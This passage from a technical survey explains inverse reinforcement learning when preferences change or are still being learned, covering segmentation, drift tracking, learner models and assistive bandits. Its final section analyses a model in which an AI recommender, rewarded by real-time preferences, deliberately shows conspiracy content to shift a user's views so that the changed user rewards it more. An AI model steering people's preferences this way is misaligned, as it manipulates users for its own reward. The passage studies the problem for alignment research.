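| About 1.5 to 32.6 | 1 | Their taste reversed once, and the untypical trips were slips |
| Above about 32.6 | 0 | They were indifferent throughout |

A single change halfway through raises the log-likelihood by 32.6. Adding 24 more changes to explain the untypical trips, one before and one after each trip, raises it by only another 36.7, or about 1.5 per change.

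An observer who thinks the commuter's taste has a probability $p$ of changing on any given morning should use a penalty of roughly $\lambda = \ln((1-p)/p)$. A penalty of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of about 18 percent, and one of 32.6 to about one in 150 trillion. Almost any sensible belief about how often tastes change therefore leads to the conclusion that the commuter's taste reversed once.

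Shorter changes are more ambiguous. If five of the six fast trips in the first half had fallen in the same week, giving that week its own reward would raise the log-likelihood by about 14. The reward would have to change twice, so the gain is about 7 per change. An observer who puts the chance of a change at 1 in 100 per morning uses a penalty of 4.6 per change and infers that the commuter's taste changed for a week. An observer who puts it at 1 in 10,000 uses a penalty of 9.2 and treats the five trips as slips.

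### Sudden switches

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) starts from Ng and Russell's linear program, which requires every observed action to be optimal under one reward. Someone who walks to a café and then back past the same corner to a bus stop violates this requirement, because no reward on places alone makes both directions strictly best at that corner. The program may then return only the all-zero reward. Zhu and colleagues therefore split the record into segments and solve the program for each one separately, comparing actions only in the states the demonstrator visited during that segment. If an action would always lead out of those states, the program treats it as staying put.

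The method was tested with a simulated snake on a grid of 48 by 48 squares. One square held a reward, and whenever the snake reached it, the reward moved to a random square. Over 2,022 actions the reward moved 48 times. The method found the right square in every segment, and the inferred rewards predicted 94 percent of the snake's actions. The calculations took less than half a second in total.

However, the researchers told the method when each change happened, which makes this game very easy. Each segment ends when the snake reaches the reward, so an observer who knows when a segment ends can find the reward by looking at where the snake is at that moment. The test shows that the method can handle short segments with conflicting goals, but not that it can find the changes. Zhu and colleagues suggest using a separate method for that, such as change-point detection, which looks for points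 in a series of data where the pattern shifts.

Shehab and colleagues also infer when the reward changes. They look for the sequence of rewards that reproduces the behaviour of a maximum causal entropy demonstrator with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task.

1. Set the value of everything after the last step to zero.
2. Find the longest stretch up to that point that one fixed reward can explain. Testing a stretch means solving a set of linear equations, and the algorithm finds the earliest possible start by repeatedly halving the range of dates.
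3. Record a change at the start of the stretch, and use the values of the states there as the end point for the stretch before it.
4. Repeat until the beginning of the task.

It might seem risky to settle the last stretch before looking at the earlier ones. Many rewards can explain the last stretch, and they imply different values for the states at its start. A poor choice could then make the earlier behaviour harder to explain. Potential shaping removes this risk. If one choice gives each state a value that is higher by $\delta(s)$ than another choice does, the earlier stretch needs only the extra reward

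$$\delta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\delta(s')].$$

This addition is the same at every step, so a fixed reward stays fixed. Choosing the longest possible stretch is therefore always safe, and the algorithm finds the fewest possible changes in reasonable computing time.

The experiment used a 5-by-5 grid and 50-step tasks in which the reward changed five times, at random. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found every change. When it estimated the policy from simulated trajectories, it allowed a margin of error around each estimated probability. The table shows averages over ten sets of rewards. Agreement is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the inferred periods match the true ones and averages 0 for random guesses.

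| Trajectories | Agreement with the true periods | Changes found (true number: 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.97 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |

The algorithm missed changes because of the margin of error in the estimated action probabilities. With 200,000 trajectories spread evenly over the grid, the observer sees each square about 8,000 times at each step. For an action that the agent takes a fifth of the time, the estimated log-probability could then be wrong by about 0.14 at the experiment's confidence level. The smallest changes altered each reward by at most 0.1, so a fixed reward could often explain the behaviour both before and after a change. With 8 million trajectories, the margin falls to about 0.02. The algorithm sometimes found too few changes when data was limited, but it never found too many.

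Someone who drives to work 250 times a year would need 32,000 years to make 8 million trips. Every trajectory must also go through the same changes at the same steps. An animal that becomes thirsty after about the same time in every session could come close to meeting this requirement, but a commuter whose taste reverses once in a lifetime provides only one example of the change.

### Gradual drift

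Preferences can also drift. To track this drift, Hughes and colleagues keep a probability distribution over the person's reward parameters and update it with IRL estimates from short windows of observation. They treat a large shift between updates as a sign that the person's intent has changed. In a simulated environment, the method tracked changing rewards, and a robot that used it improved its team's performance.

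A longer window gives a more precise estimate but takes longer to reflect a change in preference. In the first half of the record, the commuter's true preference is 2, and an estimate from ten mornings is typically off by about 1. In 28 percent of such windows all ten trips are scenic, and the best-fitting preference is then infinite unless the observer uses a prior. A window of 50 mornings reduces the typical error to about 0.4. But 25 mornings after the reversal, half of that window still comes from before it, so the estimate is about 0.

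An algorithm can avoid windows by adjusting its estimate slightly after every trip. Let $w_t$ be the estimated preference for the scenic route on morning $t$, and $p(w_t)$ the probability it implies. Let $x_t$ be 1 if the commuter takes the scenic route and 0 if not. The update is the gradient step from maximum entropy IRL, with a constant step size $\mu$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \mu\,(x_t - p(w_t)).$$

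With $\mu = 0.1$, the estimate typically stays within about 0.2 of the true value while the commuter's taste is stable, but takes about 35 mornings to cross zero after the reversal. With $\mu = 0.5$, it crosses after about 7 mornings, but its typical error is 0.5.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, proves how a more elaborate algorithm with a constant step size tracks a changing reward. The reward jumps between a finite number of possibilities according to a Markov chain, in which the chance of each jump depends only on the current one. The algorithm isn't given the chain. If the jumps are much rarer than the algorithm's adjustments, the reward is practically constant while the algorithm adjusts. If the two happen at similar rates, the estimate follows the jumps. If the jumps are much more frequent, the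 algorithm learns only the long-run average. Similarly, a commuter who alternated daily between the two opposite tastes would look indifferent under the simple update with $\mu = 0.1$.

The theorem describes the limit as the steps become very small, so it doesn't give the error for any particular step size. The observer also needs information that people don't reveal through ordinary behaviour, such as choosing a road. Krishnamurthy assumes that the demonstrator is a learning machine, such as a radar that adapts its signals, and that the observer sees the machine's noisy gradients, the directions in which it could adjust its settings to earn more reward. The algorithm moves a test point in these directions with some added randomness, so the point spends more time where the reward is high. The logarithm of how often the point visits each setting estimates the reward there.

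Ashwood and colleagues proposed dynamic IRL in 2022 to describe animal behaviour. Shehab and colleagues explain that its reward weights follow a Gaussian random walk, which means that each weight changes at each step by a random amount from a bell-shaped distribution. If that distribution has standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-probability of a sequence of weights includes the penalty

$$\sum_t \frac{(w_{t+1} - w_t)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

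Under a random-walk model, an overnight reversal from 2 to −2 has a penalty of $16/(2\sigma^2)$, while twenty daily changes of 0.2 have a total penalty of $0.8/(2\sigma^2)$, one twentieth as much. Under a switching model with a fixed penalty per change, the overnight reversal has a penalty of $\lambda$ and the gradual one $20\lambda$. A random-walk model therefore tends to turn a sudden reversal into a gradual one, while a switching model tends to turn a gradual change into a few large jumps. Plenty of data can outweigh these tendencies, but with little data the shape of the inferred change may come mostly from the model.

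### A few shared features

A reward may change often but in simple ways. For example, a mouse's interest in water and in its nest may vary all day while nothing else matters to it. The second method from Shehab and colleagues assumes that the reward at every step is a mixture of the same few features, with weights that can change in any way. The observer doesn't have to specify the features in advance.

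To find them, the algorithm represents the reward function for each step as a column of a matrix. If two features are enough, every column is a mixture of the same two columns, and the matrix has rank 2. The algorithm therefore looks for a matrix of low rank whose columns reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. Minimising the rank directly is very hard, so it minimises the nuclear norm instead, which standard software can do reliably. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches space in different directions.

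In the test, a simulated agent's interest in a home square and a water square followed random walks. The method recovered both features, while dynamic IRL recovered a noisier version. However, dynamic IRL had far fewer demonstrations because it could not handle as many. Different pairs of features can describe exactly the same rewards, so the researchers aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them. Someone studying a real mouse could not do this because they would not have the true features.

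The researchers then used the inferred rewards to plan in two new grids, one with barriers and one with squares that were hard to leave. They scored each resulting policy by how well it predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. In this table, scores closer to zero are better.

| Reward used for planning | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True changing reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
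| Shared-feature method | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Dynamic IRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The shared-feature method came closest to the true reward in both grids. But the fixed-reward method did better than dynamic IRL in the grid with barriers, even though the agent's preferences changed. The fixed-reward method had an advantage because it was given the true features. A model that allows for change can transfer worse than one that doesn't if it gets other parts of the reward wrong. All the methods learned from the agent's exact policy, so the test doesn't show how well they would transfer with limited data.

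### Hidden modes

An animal that gets thirsty, drinks and gets thirsty again returns to preferences it had before. A model with hidden modes has a small set of reward functions and a probability of switching from each one to the others, so it can use all the periods of thirst as evidence about the same reward function.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* allows several reward functions within a single trajectory and lets the probability of a switch depend on the state. For example, thirst may be more likely to end at the water. The observer doesn't know when the switches happened or what the rewards were, and each would help to infer the other. The paper uses expectation-maximisation, which starts from a guess and alternates between two steps:

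1. Given the current rewards and switching probabilities, calculate how likely each reward was to be active at each moment.
2. Fit each reward again, giving more weight to the moments when it was probably active, and update the switching probabilities.

The assumed chance of switching serves as the penalty on change. Suppose an observer knows that the commuter has two modes, taking the scenic route on 88 percent of mornings in one and 12 percent in the other. The commuter has clearly been in the scenic mode but now takes the fast route three mornings in a row. If the chance of switching is 1 percent per morning, the probability that the commuter is now in the other mode is 82 percent. If it is 0.1 percent, the probability is 31 percent. The observer could estimate this chance from a long record with many switches, but not reliably from a record with only one.

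SWIRL, a later method for animal behaviour, combines switching rewards with dependence on the animal's history. A mouse that leaves one corner of a maze for another may have switched to a new goal, or it may have wanted all along to go where it had not been recently. A model that ignores history could represent the second possibility only as a series of switches.

Even an observer who knows exactly when the modes change can't learn everything about the rewards. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward, even up to an added constant. The seasons are an example, because nobody can make winter last longer. An observer can therefore learn which route the commuter prefers in each season, but not whether the drive is worth more to them in winter or in summer.

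### Drivers, Twitter users and a dam operator

Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning*, applied IRL to records of real people. Their method needs neither a model of the environment nor any further interaction with it. It relies on the fact that an optimal demonstrator can't gain anything from a small change in policy. Suppose that leaving home one minute earlier would cost a commuter a minute of sleep and save two minutes in traffic. If the commuter's departure time is optimal, the loss and the gain must balance, so a minute of sleep is worth two minutes in traffic to them. In general, the method first fits a policy with parameters $\theta$ to the behaviour, then looks for weights $w$ that satisfy

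$$\nabla_\theta F(\pi_\theta)\, w = 0,$$

where the matrix $\nabla_\theta F(\pi_\theta)$ describes how the expected total of each feature responds to a small change in each parameter. The data give only a noisy estimate of this matrix, so the method chooses the weights that make the estimate most probable.

Likmeta and colleagues model a demonstrator whose goals change by dividing a long record into shorter trajectories and choosing the number of periods in advance. The algorithm finds the best weights for every possible run of consecutive trajectories. It then chooses the dates separating the periods that make the whole record most probable, using dynamic programming, which builds the best solution for a long record from the best solutions for shorter ones. With 100 trajectories there are 5,050 possible runs, each with its own IRL problem. Fixing the number of periods replaces the penalty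 on change, since an extra period never makes the best fit worse.

They used this method to study the operator who controls the release of water from Lake Como in northern Italy. The river that flows out of the lake supplies eight hydroelectric plants.

Their other two studies looked for differences between people instead of changes over time. Ten people drove in a motorway simulator for about five and a half hours in total, and the algorithm sorted them into four groups with different priorities. Three drivers kept to the right-hand lane except to overtake, while another group cared mostly about keeping up their speed. When the researchers asked for more than four groups, the new groups had weights close to those of existing ones, which suggested that four were enough. The same check could help decide how many periods to divide behaviour into, because two neighbouring periods with almost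 the same weights are probably a single period.

The researchers said the results were hard to evaluate because they had no true rewards to compare with the drivers' inferred ones. As a partial check, they trained a simulated driver to maximise each group's inferred reward. Under that reward, the simulated driver usually scored higher than the human drivers, and the drivers in the group scored higher than those outside it. For one group, the training failed to produce a good policy.

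The Twitter study inferred why 14 users shared other people's posts. One group tended to share every popular post, and most of its accounts turned out to be commercial, which fits the inferred goal. But the data didn't show which posts the users had seen, so the researchers assumed that each user saw a random 1 percent of the posts from the accounts they followed. If a user had seen mostly popular posts, the algorithm could have inferred a preference for them that only reflected what Twitter showed the user.

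### Did the preference change?

The snake, the agents in the 5 by 5 grids and the human team-mate in the work by Hughes and colleagues were simulated, so the researchers could compare the inferred rewards with the ones they had set. In the snake game and the grids, only the reward changed during the task, so any lasting change in behaviour had to come from the reward. Good results in these two settings therefore don't show that a method can distinguish a new preference from a new belief, a new obstacle or growing skill.

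Of the three studies of real people, only the one at Lake Como looked for changes over time in what someone wanted. Likmeta and colleagues write that an expert's behaviour may change because the expert's objectives or the environment has changed, and they treat both as changes in the expert's intentions. If a new rule forced the operator to keep more water in the lake, this method could infer that the operator now cared less about the power plants downstream.

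The four explanations of the commuter's record, from a new preference to unseen roadworks, all involve one change on the same date, so they give the record the same log-likelihood of −36.7. The comparison with −69.3 is strong evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct. A better fit or a different penalty would not solve this problem.

To test whether a method detects changes in preference, an experimenter would have to change a preference and keep everything else the same. This could be done with mice by letting them drink before some sessions in a maze and not before others, without giving the algorithm this information, and checking whether the inferred weight on water is higher in the sessions when they were thirsty. For a dam operator, the nearest equivalent would be to compare the inferred dates of preference changes with records of new regulations,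 dry years and changes of staff.

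## What can be inferred from a person who is still learning?

A new dam operator may change how much water they release from month to month because they are still learning how the lake responds. Their policy changes while their reward function, which describes what they want, stays fixed. When Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, he asked whether an observer could find the reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning", as Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) recall in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*. Most later methods assumed that the demonstrator had finished learning.

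Suppose a commuter moves to a new town with three routes to work, tries each one five times, and then always takes the scenic route. After 20 mornings, the commuter has taken the scenic route 10 times and each of the others 5 times. An observer who assumes a fixed Boltzmann policy with $\beta = 1$ infers that the scenic route is worth $\ln(10/5) \approx 0.7$ more than either of the others. The inferred difference grows to 2.9 after 100 mornings, when the count is 90 to 5, and to 5.3 after 1,000, although the commuter's preference never changed. The observer also concludes that the commuter likes the two rejected routes equally, although one may be far worse than the other.

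### When a learner reveals more than an expert

Giles and Chan include learning in the behavioural model. Their simulated learner keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state, starting at zero, and chooses between actions with the Boltzmann formula. After each trajectory, it adjusts its estimates towards the rewards it received. The observer knows the learning rule but not the reward function. For each candidate reward function, the observer calculates the value estimates the learner would have formed from its earlier trajectories, and the probability of the next trajectory given those estimates. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over reward functions, as in Bayesian IRL.

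The simplest example has two actions. One usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but with probability $\varepsilon$ the fruits are swapped. Suppose a person values the fruit they like at 1 and the other at −1, with $\beta = 1$. An expert who knows the odds is $e^{2(1-2\varepsilon)}$ times as likely to choose the better action as the worse one. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, an observer who sees the expert choose the same action twice can infer which fruit they like with odds of about 25 to 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, the odds are only 2.2 to 1, and at 0.5 the observer learns nothing from the expert's choices.

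A beginner's first choice is random. If it produces an apple and the beginner takes that result as their estimate, they will repeat the action 73 percent of the time if they like apples and 27 percent if they don't. Seeing a repeat therefore gives the observer odds of 2.7 to 1 that the beginner likes apples. These odds don't depend on $\varepsilon$ because the beginner reacts only to the fruit they got, whereas the expert takes account of how unreliable the action is.

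Giles and Chan also built an environment with four states, three actions and four reward functions that differ by potential shaping, so a Boltzmann expert behaves identically under all of them. Watching the expert for 500 trajectories gave the observer no information about which reward function was the true one. When the observer watched a learner with $\beta = 5$ instead, the posterior probability of the true reward function approached 1.

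The earlier two-state example suggests why. Under the shaped reward, moving from A to B earns 9, and a later loss offsets this gain. A beginner who has not yet discovered the loss is drawn to B, while a beginner with the true reward is not. But an observer can use this difference to identify the reward only by assuming what the beginner expected at the start. If someone with the shaped reward already expected to lose 10 in B, they would value the move at $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$, the same as a beginner with the true reward who expected nothing. If both learned by Q-learning, a standard rule that adds the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next state, they would behave identically throughout.

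In a 5-by-5 grid with a hole and two reward squares, each worth 0 to 4, the observer had to choose among 25 reward functions. Over 150 runs, the learner revealed more than the expert when choices were fairly random ($\beta = 2$), and less when they were consistent ($\beta = 10$). In small random MDPs, each of the learner's trajectories revealed less than one of the expert's, but together they revealed more than the expert's did, usually within the first 30. An expert keeps demonstrating nearly the same good plan, whereas a learner's reactions also show how much they like the results of other plans.

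The benefit disappears if the observer ignores the fact that the person is learning. In the grid, each reward function had a prior probability of 4 percent. When the observer mistook a learner for an expert, the probability of the true reward function was barely higher after 181 trajectories. The observer did about as badly when it mistook an expert for a learner. The early trajectories were the most misleading, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording their demonstrations.

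Getting the details of the learning wrong did less harm than ignoring learning. Giles and Chan varied a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much the learner relies on rewards it received later in the trajectory, rather than on its existing estimates. When the true value was 0.5, the observer gave the right reward function a probability of at least 20 percent for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8. But for the worst combinations of true and assumed values, the results were close to those from ignoring learning. All the demonstrators were simulated, and the observer always knew $\beta$.

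### Helping someone who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a robot that helps tidy the desk of someone who doesn't yet know which layout they like. The robot may see them try several layouts. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options whose average rewards are unknown, like a row of slot machines. In each round, the person suggests an option, the robot decides which option to carry out, and the person receives the reward. The robot never sees the reward and has to infer it from the person's suggestions.

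If the person already knows what they like and only occasionally makes a mistake, the robot can choose the option they have suggested most often. Its expected regret, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option, then stays finite however long they continue.

The same strategy can fail with a learner. Suppose the fast route always gives a commuter 0.5, while the scenic route gives 1 on 70 percent of mornings and 0 on foggy ones, for an average of 0.7. Among commuters who always take the route with the best average so far, the 30 percent whose first scenic trip is in fog will never take that route again. More data make their mistake look more like a preference. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot following the most frequent suggestion can make this kind of error permanent. A robot can do better by trying every option from time to time, so that the person finds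 out what each is like. It can then learn the best option if the person suggests the one with the highest average so far more often than any other.

This was tested with simulated people in games of 50 rounds with four options, each paying 1 or 0. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward, depending on what the robot assumed about the person.

| How the person learns | Robot has the correct model | Robot assumes an expert who sometimes slips | Robot assumes the best option so far, with occasional random tries |
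|---|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Repeats after a 1, switches after a 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Thompson sampling (chooses each option as often as they think it is the best) | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Favours options they are unsure about | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Near-optimal learning (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

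When the robot assumed the person was an expert, four of the five learners did worse than they would have without its help. A rough model of learning helped every learner except the near-optimal one, who had little to gain. Even the correct model hurt that learner slightly, because the robot's training was only approximate. Other wrong models of learning were harmful, and someone who mostly chose the best option so far lost about 2.2 when the robot assumed Thompson sampling.

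A person who repeats a choice after a reward of 1 and switches after a 0 learns badly alone and never stops choosing poor options. But the robot can work out exactly what the last reward was from each suggestion the person makes, so it can do the learning instead. With the robot's help, this person's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the best learner achieved without help. A person who learns well may be harder to help than one who learns badly but reacts predictably.

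### Two definitions of a learner

Giles and Chan assume that the observer knows the learning rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can guarantee knowing only that the person learns successfully. They define success in two ways.

A no-regret learner has a total regret of at most $f(T)$ after $T$ choices, where $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. If $f(T) = \sqrt{T}$, for example, the average regret per choice is at most 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000. The definition does not specify how the person chooses.

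A converging Boltzmann learner chooses with the Boltzmann formula, using an estimate $\hat R_t$ of the reward function $R^*$ that improves over time. With a single state, the requirement is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a |\hat R_t(a) - R^*(a)| \le f(T),$$

where $f(T)$ again grows more slowly than $T$. The rationality parameter $\beta$ stays fixed, so the person goes on making slips even after learning the rewards perfectly.

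The observer predicts a reward function $R_t$ at every step. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the error in three ways, each summed over all the steps:

1. Best action: the reward someone would lose by taking the action that $R_t$ ranks highest.
2. Boltzmann policy: the KL divergence between the Boltzmann policies for $R_t$ and $R^*$.
3. Reward values: the largest difference between $R_t$ and $R^*$ for any action.

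A prediction succeeds if its average error approaches zero as $T$ grows. The results are the same for one state and for several.

| Learner | Best action | Boltzmann policy | Reward values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Proved possible | Proved impossible | Proved impossible |
| Converging Boltzmann | Conjectured possible | Conjectured possible | Proved possible |

### Copying the last action

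For a no-regret learner with a single state, the observer can find the best action by predicting a reward of 1 for whatever the person did last and 0 for everything else. Anyone who follows this prediction repeats the person's choices one step late. They lose what the person lost, plus at most 1 for the first step, when there is nothing to copy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total error is therefore at most

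$$1 + f(T).$$

If the commuter loses 10 in total over 100 mornings while learning the routes, an observer who predicts each choice by copying the previous one loses at most 11. With several states, the observer copies the commuter's last action in the current state and loses at most the number of states plus $f(T)$, the commuter's total loss over $T$ mornings.

This is imitation expressed as a reward function. It can't correct the person's mistakes any faster than the person does, and if the best route closes, it can't be used to choose among the others, because they all have a predicted reward of 0.

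### Why a no-regret learner does not reveal strengths of preference

The proof of impossibility uses a person who takes the same action every time. Suppose the commuter has two routes and takes the scenic one every morning. They have no regret if both routes are worth 0.5, and none if the scenic route is worth 1 and the fast one 0. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases and must make the same prediction. The two reward functions differ by 0.5 on each route, so any prediction is off by at least 0.25 in one of the cases. After 100 mornings, the total error is at least 25 in one of them, and it grows in proportion to $T$. The two reward functions also give different Boltzmann policies, so the observer can't match the policy either.

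This person hardly seems to be learning, but the definition allows for a lucky first guess because it limits how much a person may lose without requiring them to try other options. Exploration alone would not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues describe a no-regret learner who tries options at random for a fixed period, then commits to the one with the best average. How often this learner tries a bad option doesn't depend on how bad it is, so we can infer from their choices which option won, but not by how much.

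### Averaging a Boltzmann learner's choices

A converging Boltzmann learner never stops trying the alternatives, and tries the better ones more often. The observer can therefore use the averaging strategy, which treats the whole record as if the policy had been fixed. Let $p_t(a)$ be the share of past choices that were action $a$, and $m_t$ the average of $\log p_t$ over all the actions. The prediction is

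$$R_t(a) = \frac{\log p_t(a) - m_t}{\beta}.$$

Subtracting the average makes the rewards sum to zero, since no choice could reveal a constant added to all of them.

Suppose the scenic route is worth 1 more than the fast one, but for the first 50 mornings the commuter thinks they are equal. With $\beta = 1$, they take the scenic route on half of those mornings and on 73 percent of mornings afterwards. After 100 mornings, the expected share of scenic trips is about 62 percent, which gives an estimated difference of 0.47. The estimate rises to 0.94 after 1,000 mornings and 0.99 after 10,000. The early choices still bias the estimate, but the bias shrinks as they become a smaller share of the record.

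Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, once each of the $k$ actions has appeared, the error at step $t$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa_t}\left(\frac{2}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2k(T-1)/\epsilon)}{t-1}} + \frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}\right)$$

with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. The square root comes from chance variation in the choices, and the last term from the person's own mistaken estimates. The number $\kappa_t$ is the smallest probability of any action, in the record or under the true Boltzmann policy, so rarely chosen actions make the bound much weaker. For this commuter and a 95 percent guarantee, the bound is about 4 after 100 mornings, which is useless for normalised rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. After 10,000 it is about 0.4.

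When there are several states, the strategy recovers the differences in long-run value between the actions in each state. It does not recover how much better one state is than another, so it cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that total errors in inferring a Boltzmann learner's best action and policy grow with $\sqrt{T}$. With a single state, weaker guarantees already follow from the result on reward values. If no predicted reward is off by more than $e$, the action with the highest predicted reward is at most $2e$ worse than the best one. The conjectured bounds would not depend on the rarest action and would also cover the period before the person has tried everything.

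### Using a known learning rule

If the observer knows exactly how a no-regret learner explores, they may be able to recover the strengths of preference after all. Guo and colleagues study an algorithm that tries the remaining options in turn and drops one when its average reward falls below the highest average by twice a margin of error. After $n$ tries of each option, in a task of $T$ choices, the margin is $\sqrt{2\log T / n}$. Over 100,000 choices, an option dropped after 500 tries must be about 0.43 worse than the best, and one dropped after 2,000 tries about 0.21 worse. No method can have a worst-case error much below $1/\sqrt{n}$, because the learner's information about an option is no more precise than that.

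Laboratories that use such an algorithm to search for good ways of charging batteries know its rule, and could use old records to estimate how well the rejected methods worked. When the learner is a person, the rule is unknown. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) assumes only that the learner's policy improves over time, and its observer could outperform the learner by maximising the inferred reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes a small, known learning rate and a complete record of states and actions.

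*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) has an easier aim, which is to infer how much better the person currently believes one option is than another. It studies learners similar to Thompson sampling, whose choice probabilities depend on the estimated reward of each option and the uncertainty about it. The uncertainty depends only on how often the person has tried each option, so the observer can calculate it and solve for the differences in estimated reward. The calculation becomes unreliable as the person settles on one option, because large and very large differences lead to almost the same behaviour. For the commuter who met fog on the first trip, the method would also recover their beliefs about the scenic route rather than how much they would enjoy it on average.

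### Do people learn this way?

Online advertising provides some evidence about real learners. Advertisers bid repeatedly for positions on a search page, and economists want to infer what a click is worth to each of them. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) assumes only that bidders have low regret, meaning that no single fixed bid would have earned them much more over the whole period. For any supposed value of a click, the observer can calculate what other bids would have earned, and keep the values for which the bidder's regret is small. This can reveal the strength of a preference because the observer knows the auction's rules and everyone's bids, and lacks only the value of a click to the bidder.

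In Microsoft's data, some listings had almost no regret, but most had substantial regret, which Nekipelov and colleagues took as a sign that bidders were still learning. They could not check this because nobody knew the bidders' true values. Many large advertisers use bidding software, so the data only partly reflect human behaviour.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) assigned each participant a value per click, so they knew the true values. The 120 participants played in groups of five, each in 1,500 simulated auctions over 25 minutes. Regret fell with practice to around 15 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned. But in the second half of the game, it was below 6 percent for the players with the highest value and above 50 percent for those with the lowest, who kept bidding too much, perhaps because they wanted to win. High regret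 can therefore mean that someone has a low value and a persistent bias, not that they are still learning. Values inferred by assuming low regret were at least as accurate as those inferred by assuming, as economists usually do, that bidders have reached an equilibrium, but both methods made large errors for the low-value players.

The converging Boltzmann learner has less support. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores people's limited ability to work out values, since its estimates must eventually become exact. Their theorems also require the true reward to stay fixed while the person discovers it. Nisan and Noti's players had a fixed reward because the value of a click was a number in the game, but someone listening to jazz for the first time may not have one, because listening can change how much they like it.

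## Which preferences should a system serve when its actions change them?

Suppose a music service keeps playing jazz to a listener who prefers pop, and after a month she loves jazz. Even a perfect record of her tastes, showing pop in March and jazz in April, would not settle whether the service should have played pop in March because she wanted it then, or jazz because she is glad of it now. If the service is rewarded for high ratings, it also has an incentive to move her towards whichever taste is easier to satisfy.

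Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem separately from the difficulty of estimating a changing reward. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, they assumed that the system already knows every reward function a person could have and how each action would change it.

### Dynamic-reward MDPs

A dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) is an MDP in which the person's reward function can change and the system's actions can change it. Besides the states $S$ and the system's actions $A$, it has a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states that the person can be in, and a reward function $R_\theta$ for each cognitive state $\theta$. The transition probabilities cover the world and the person together:

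$$\tau(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Other models let a machine affect a person's behaviour but not their goals. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a robot opens doors for someone in a maze while inferring where they want to go. The robot's choices change the person's route but not their destination, which could also change in a DR-MDP.

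In Carroll and colleagues' model, a cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because methods such as IRL often can't separate them. The commuter with a new, false belief could therefore count as having a new reward function, as could the commuter with a new preference. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count a change of belief this way, but their model does so when the method of learning rewards can't separate beliefs from preferences.

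Each reward function can score every step, including steps taken while the person was in a different cognitive state. A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if no other policy has a higher expected undiscounted total of $R_\theta$ over the task's horizon of $H$ steps. If one policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach, the system can follow it. Otherwise, the DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous.

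### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. At the next step, he is a conspiracy theorist if it showed him the content and has his natural views if it did nothing. His two reward functions are as follows:

| System's action | Bob with his natural views | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
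| Show conspiracy content | −100 | 100 |

With his natural views, Bob wants the system never to show him such content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, but as a conspiracy theorist he wants the system always to show it to him. No policy is best under both reward functions, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

The real-time objective judges each step by the reward function Bob has at that step:

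$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to this, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time. If Bob starts with his natural views, doing nothing for $H$ steps earns $10H$. Showing him conspiracy content at every step costs 100 at first and earns 100 at each later step, for a total of

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200.$$

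Over two steps, doing nothing earns a total reward of 20 and showing the content earns 0. Over three steps, showing the content earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, and the gap grows with each further step. For any horizon longer than two steps, a system with the real-time objective will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

The same thing happens in a wider class of cases. Suppose the person can change only once and every action has a certain outcome. Carroll and colleagues prove that the real-time objective then favours the change over any long enough horizon if the changed person can receive a higher average reward per step than the original person could without changing.

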